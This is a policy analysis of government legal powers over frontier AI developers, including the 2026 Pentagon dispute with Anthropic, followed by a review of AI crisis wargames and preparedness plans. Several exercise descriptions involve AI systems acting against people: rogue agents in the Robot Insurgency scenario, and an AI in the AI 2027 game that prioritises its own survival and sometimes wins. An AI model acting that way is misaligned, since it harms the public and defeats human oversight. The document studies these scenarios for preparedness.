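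In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for most purposes, but its contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act to make it serve the Pentagon without the two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records these threats. Hegseth chose exclusion, so no court had to decide whether the Act would have allowed him to force Anthropic to drop the restrictions.

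In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. It could demand several things, and its legal position would be different for each:

- **Reports.** The Biden administration relied on the Act's seventh title for the reporting requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. A president could try this again without waiting for Congress, and could ask how much AI is speeding up a company's research.
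- **The existing model, without the company's restrictions.** The government could say it was ordering a product that Anthropic already sells. Anthropic could reply that it had never sold Claude on those terms, so this would be a new product.
- **A retrained model.** If officials wanted Anthropic to train Claude to do things it now refuses, they would more clearly be asking for a new product. The Act's definition of services does include developing critical technology, which gives the government an argument, but courts often want clear words from Congress before they accept so large a power.

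Stopping a training run would be harder still. A president could try to deprive it of computing power by allocating the company's data centres to defence work. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War. Congress created the power to get goods produced, so a judge might well reject its use to halt training.

The Act no longer allows a takeover, because Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies under the Act would require Congress to restore that power. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A wilful violation of the first title carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the prison term would probably worry executives more than the fine. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the extension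 in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only through September 2026, according to Lawfare.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses the Act for most American sanctions. It could probably use it to stop an American developer from serving a named Chinese company, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

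The Act is a poor basis for a general ban on foreign users. Congress barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that a model's answers also qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review, this route has an even weaker legal basis than the one Commerce took.

The Act would be weaker still against work inside the United States. It lets the president confiscate foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack, but an American company is not foreign property merely because it has some foreign shareholders. Officials could use the Act to demand records of a developer's foreign dealings, but not to stop American researchers from training a model in Texas for American customers.

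### The supply-chain-risk designation

A supply-chain-risk designation excludes a company from some or all military work because officials believe an enemy could use its products for spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

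The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252 of the military code on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government had suggested that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude on military systems, but later accepted that the company had none and that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. Lin added that the ban on unrelated business with contractors went beyond what the law allowed.

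The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on secure purchasing. On 25 September it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

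The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot depend on a supplier that might cut it off. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That would be a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a weak reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur, especially when Hegseth had just considered declaring it essential to national security. By spring the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newer models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

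Designation puts pressure on a company but does not give the government control of it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it kept its weights, staff and data centres, and went on to release Mythos and Fable. A government worried about an imminent breakthrough would gain little from designation, and might lose the insight into the company's models that it had through its contracts.

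### Invention secrecy

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. The inventor can claim compensation but may face prison for disclosing the invention.

The NSA has used the Act against cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after he applied to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested.

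The Act would do little to control frontier AI because its secrecy orders apply to patent applications, and developers can keep their best training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Even if an order covered a method, it would restrict disclosure, so the company might still be able to use the method internally.

American law is much stricter about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Officials who wanted to keep a breakthrough in training methods secret would probably have to ask for voluntary cooperation, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography.

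### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman's case was in the weakest group because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize factories in labour disputes.

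A president who seized an AI company today would face a similar problem. A few old laws let the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but Congress wrote them for factories that make weapons and supplies, and a court might not accept that they cover a research company. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act has lapsed, which would also count against the president.

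Truman held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and the owners could then take them back in much the same state. If the government seized an AI company, officials could copy the weights and learn the training methods in that time, and no judge could make them forget the methods. To prevent this, the company would need a court order within hours, and judges are often reluctant to intervene that quickly when a president claims an emergency.

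Congress could authorise a takeover, as it did in 1946 when it gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which usually means market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so copying a company's weights and methods could also require payment. Anthropic alone was valued at $965 billion in a funding round shortly before the June order, roughly as much as the United States spends on defence in a year.

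The government can usually take property first and argue about the price later, so the Takings Clause would not delay a seizure that Congress had authorised. Without that authorisation, an offer to pay would not make the seizure lawful. The price would be hard to settle. A company on the verge of transformative AI might be worth many trillions of dollars, but a judge could reasonably value it at far less if the government had the power to forbid the company to use the technology.

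The table summarises what each American power could do.

| Power | Compel access? | Take over a company? | Stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Only indirectly, as leverage | No | No, but it could bar foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act, if in force | Reports, probably; models, possibly | No | Doubtful |
| Emergency economic powers | Records of foreign dealings | Not an American-owned company | Not for domestic work |
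| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No | No |
| Invention secrecy | Only to patent applications | No | No |
| Seizure authorised by Congress | Yes | Yes, with compensation | Yes |

### British powers

The British government can act faster than the American one because Parliament can change almost any law in a day. On Saturday 12 April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, Parliament passed an act that let ministers direct the use of the company's assets without changing the company's ownership. A similar act for AI could let officials direct a developer's work or order it to stop a training run.

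Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, UK ministers can block or impose conditions on purchases of companies and technology in sensitive sectors, including AI. The Act would not help them stop a company from doing its own research. In a grave emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations, which can allow property to be confiscated without compensation. Those regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

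Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has legal authority over many leading researchers. But its American parent company could keep the model weights and training compute abroad. Britain could stop the work in London, but it might have trouble taking control of a finished model.

### European Union powers

The EU has the clearest written powers over released models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission could therefore hear about a large model before its training finishes.

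Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to models that companies put on the European market. They would probably not cover a company in California that kept its best model for its own research. A company that expected transformative AI to make it immensely rich might also accept losing European customers for a while. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission could not use it to run a secret AI project or take over a developer.

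### Chinese powers

Chinese law gives the government much broader authority. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so an agency could ask a developer for its unreleased models and expect to get them. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property for military needs, with compensation. China also controls exports of some algorithms, which gives it a legal way to keep a model or training method in the country.

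China's written rules on AI have a gap much like the American one. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security reviews for many services offered to the public, but do not apply to technology that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public. This gap matters less than in the United States because officials can give informal instructions, and a Chinese company could not expect an independent court to overrule them the way Judge Lin overruled Hegseth. Beijing could probably stop a training run within a day if it knew about it, so its main difficulty would be finding out in time.

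### States without frontier companies

A state with no frontier developer can still refuse to let a company operate in its territory. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with new privacy measures. Such an order can change how a company treats local users, but it will not stop it from training its next model elsewhere.

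States that host data centres have more influence. They can make inspections a condition of building permits and power contracts, or cut off a site that breaks the rules. A developer could move the work to another country, though probably not quickly if it needed hundreds of megawatts.

A few countries control parts of the supply chain that every frontier developer needs. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has legal authority over TSMC's factories there. Using such power can provoke retaliation. In 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law to control major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips from its territory, which threatened car production in several countries. The Dutch suspended their order after about seven weeks.

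Most governments have no such leverage, and the June order showed how little say they have over models they depend on. By then Project Glasswing had expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies that run critical infrastructure. Those using Mythos 5 lost access within hours because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

A contract with Anthropic could not have protected customers outside the United States, because the company had to obey American law. They could reduce the risk of losing access by keeping a capable open-weight model on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. It would probably be less capable than the best American models, but a hospital or power company could keep using it while its government tried to negotiate access to a better one.

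## What exercises and preparations suggest governments would choose

No government has yet had to decide what to do about imminent transformative AI. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which officials and researchers play the decision-makers. American players have tended to look for ways to work with AI companies rather than take them over. They have disagreed about whether to outpace China or make a deal with it, and often found they lacked the information or plans to do either.

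### RAND's "Day After" exercises

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises based on nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* later put the number in the hundreds. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. They hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what the president should do. Then they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again.

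*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a great advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

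Better intelligence would have settled only part of this argument. Even if analysts correctly predicted when China would reach AGI, a president would still have to decide whether being second was worse than racing.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a different crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world.

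Players said an attack by China would be an act of war requiring a forceful response, including steps to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In the second turn, all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place before the crisis. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 could meet part of that need.

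All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they did not know which were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks they needed to organise a response. Ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

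European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, their government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. An American government with shares in OpenAI could face the same problem.

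In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer control the threat through its influence over FlowGPT's developer. The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

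Players in an exercise may not focus on stopping AI, even when AI caused the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups that might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

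### Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 games

In Intelligence Rising, an older and longer game, teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The game's three lead facilitators answered structured questions about what they had seen.

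Players used most of the options open to real governments:

- **Partnership and takeover.** Developers usually cooperated only when a government made them. Partnerships between the state and companies were easier in the United States, and nationalisation was easier in China.
- **A slowdown.** Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they had trouble trusting one another, and deception was common.
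- **Spying and force.** The theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events. Races often ended with the losing side using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

The facilitators found that governments reacted slowly and that American elections disrupted long-term plans. They also found that teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so players who had taken great risks to be first did not always gain a monopoly.

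The AI Futures Project runs a game based on its *AI 2027* scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people play characters such as the US president, and each 30-minute round covers a few months. AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, even if the players disagree with that forecast. Adler played the AI. A dice roll set its values, which made it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

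Which countries want a halt can largely determine how such a game ends. In one AI Futures game, a US president who took the danger seriously led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China wanted to stop but the Americans did not. China had little to offer them, and the AIs won.

### How much the games can show

None of this evidence reliably shows how often a government would choose partnership, takeover, a halt or sabotage. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and the Intelligence Rising facilitators report tendencies rather than counts.

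Even unanimous results are weak evidence of how often groups would make the same choice. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn. If only 47% of all possible groups would have wanted this, four random groups would still all have wanted it about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). RAND's groups were also not random, because it invited people who worked on AI or national security and others its contacts recommended. Those who accepted were probably more worried about AI than the average official.

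Many players had never held a government post. Smith and colleagues' figures for the four groups add up to 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and 33 analysts. In the third exercise, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

The designers also decide how fast AI improves, what the players know and when the crisis begins. In freer games, someone has to decide on the spot whether an unusual plan works. A player commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* complained that the game master had time only for "quick ad-hoc calls". Players also face no real consequences for their choices, so one who nationalises OpenAI does not have to deal with its lawyers, its investors or the next election.

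The games give stronger evidence about what governments lack. If experienced officials cannot say in a two-hour exercise who would shut down a data centre, they probably could not say in a real emergency, even if the rest of the scenario is unrealistic. The European and American groups also asked for many of the same things, including independent technical expertise, response plans and ways to coordinate with other countries.

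History provides a separate check on whether the United States would run its own project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counted how often the government had led projects of different kinds:

| Kind of project | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies (civilian and military) | 57% |
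| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Transformative AI could belong in any of these rows, so the figures support a wide range of predictions. They are more useful for predicting what form a project might take. The government most often worked through consortia and private contracts, as it did with DuPont in the Manhattan Project. This pattern and the games suggest that an American president would probably begin with a close partnership with the companies, and might call it a national project without the government owning them.

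The speed of that decision would depend on what the president wanted to do. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came three days after the company released its models, so officials can act quickly when they have a legal tool and only one company has to obey. A halt that also bound China would require negotiation, which the European players found too slow to begin during a crisis.

### Plans for an AI emergency

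Britain has an unusually developed system for emergency planning, but it does not fit AI well. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the country's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. On the shortest forecasts of late 2026, transformative AI would fall within the two-year limit. But Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, which builds up over time, rather than an acute one that could suddenly become an emergency.

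In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 of Britain's emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider this review the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They found that no department was responsible for working out what the government as a whole would need to be able to do.

They propose starting with a wide range of possible crises instead of predicting the most likely one. Britain's pandemic planning shows why. Influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19 that people without symptoms could spread.

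In a trial of this method, researchers collected 28 scenarios and 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model or cutting off its compute. They had time to assess only 13 of the 65, so the results are preliminary. A competent government could probably improvise only one of the 13. In some scenarios where people lost control of AI, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that had prepared only half of them might still fail.

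Coordination within government and with other countries was useful under almost every strategy considered. The suggested preparations are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both steps are cheap, and a government could take them before deciding whether to favour private companies, nationalisation or a halt.

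The American government has also begun to prepare, mostly for narrower problems. In the Army's second AI tabletop exercise, described by Breaking Defense, US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies faced an enemy using AI to attack military networks during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The exercise was useful practice for working with companies, but it did not address who should control transformative AI.

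In the defence law for 2026, Congress ordered a Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee to study the possible path to AGI, follow rivals' progress and propose how the military should adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. It will mainly cover the Pentagon's own use of AI, so it cannot replace a plan for the whole government.

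FAS (2026) describes a meeting at which Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed with experts how the government could prepare for misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that the risks would grow as AI gained new abilities, not depend on a single milestone. A plan that begins only when someone declares that AGI has arrived could therefore start too late.

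Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to write plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan in force from 1961 to 2003. One would cover an American pause after the discovery of a catastrophic danger, and another a threat of war from a nuclear-armed rival that believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage. Such plans would help a president who had only days to decide, though officials would have to revise them often.

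Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting CIGI report, urged governments to start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

China's leaders have publicly given similar instructions. In early 2025 China released a national emergency plan that covers AI security, and in April Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. These statements show that Beijing takes the problem seriously, but not whether it would stop a Chinese project close to overtaking the Americans.

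### Public opinion

In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 American adults, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under strict conditions and people who want a permanent ban, so it overstates support for a ban like the one Sanders proposes.

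Neither question covered a government takeover or a halt that China refused to join, and someone who wants safety rules might oppose both. The surveys also predate the Hugging Face break-in and the short-timeline forecasts of late 2026. They suggest that a president could slow American companies without much public resistance, but support might weaken if voters came to believe China was pulling ahead.

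A disaster could change opinion much faster. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were preparing for the public reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson (2026) objected in *The Day After 2* that people in cybersecurity have told this story for thirty years. In his view, they treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and use the fear the scenario creates to push Washington to act.

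As Lawson says, rehearsing a disaster does not make it more likely, and this applies to every game described here. Officials can still prepare for a catastrophe they do not expect. After a serious attack, voters might support a takeover or shutdown that they would have rejected a week earlier, and Congress would have little time to set limits on it. Players in two of the Robot Insurgency exercises could not agree whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines or to leave them alone.
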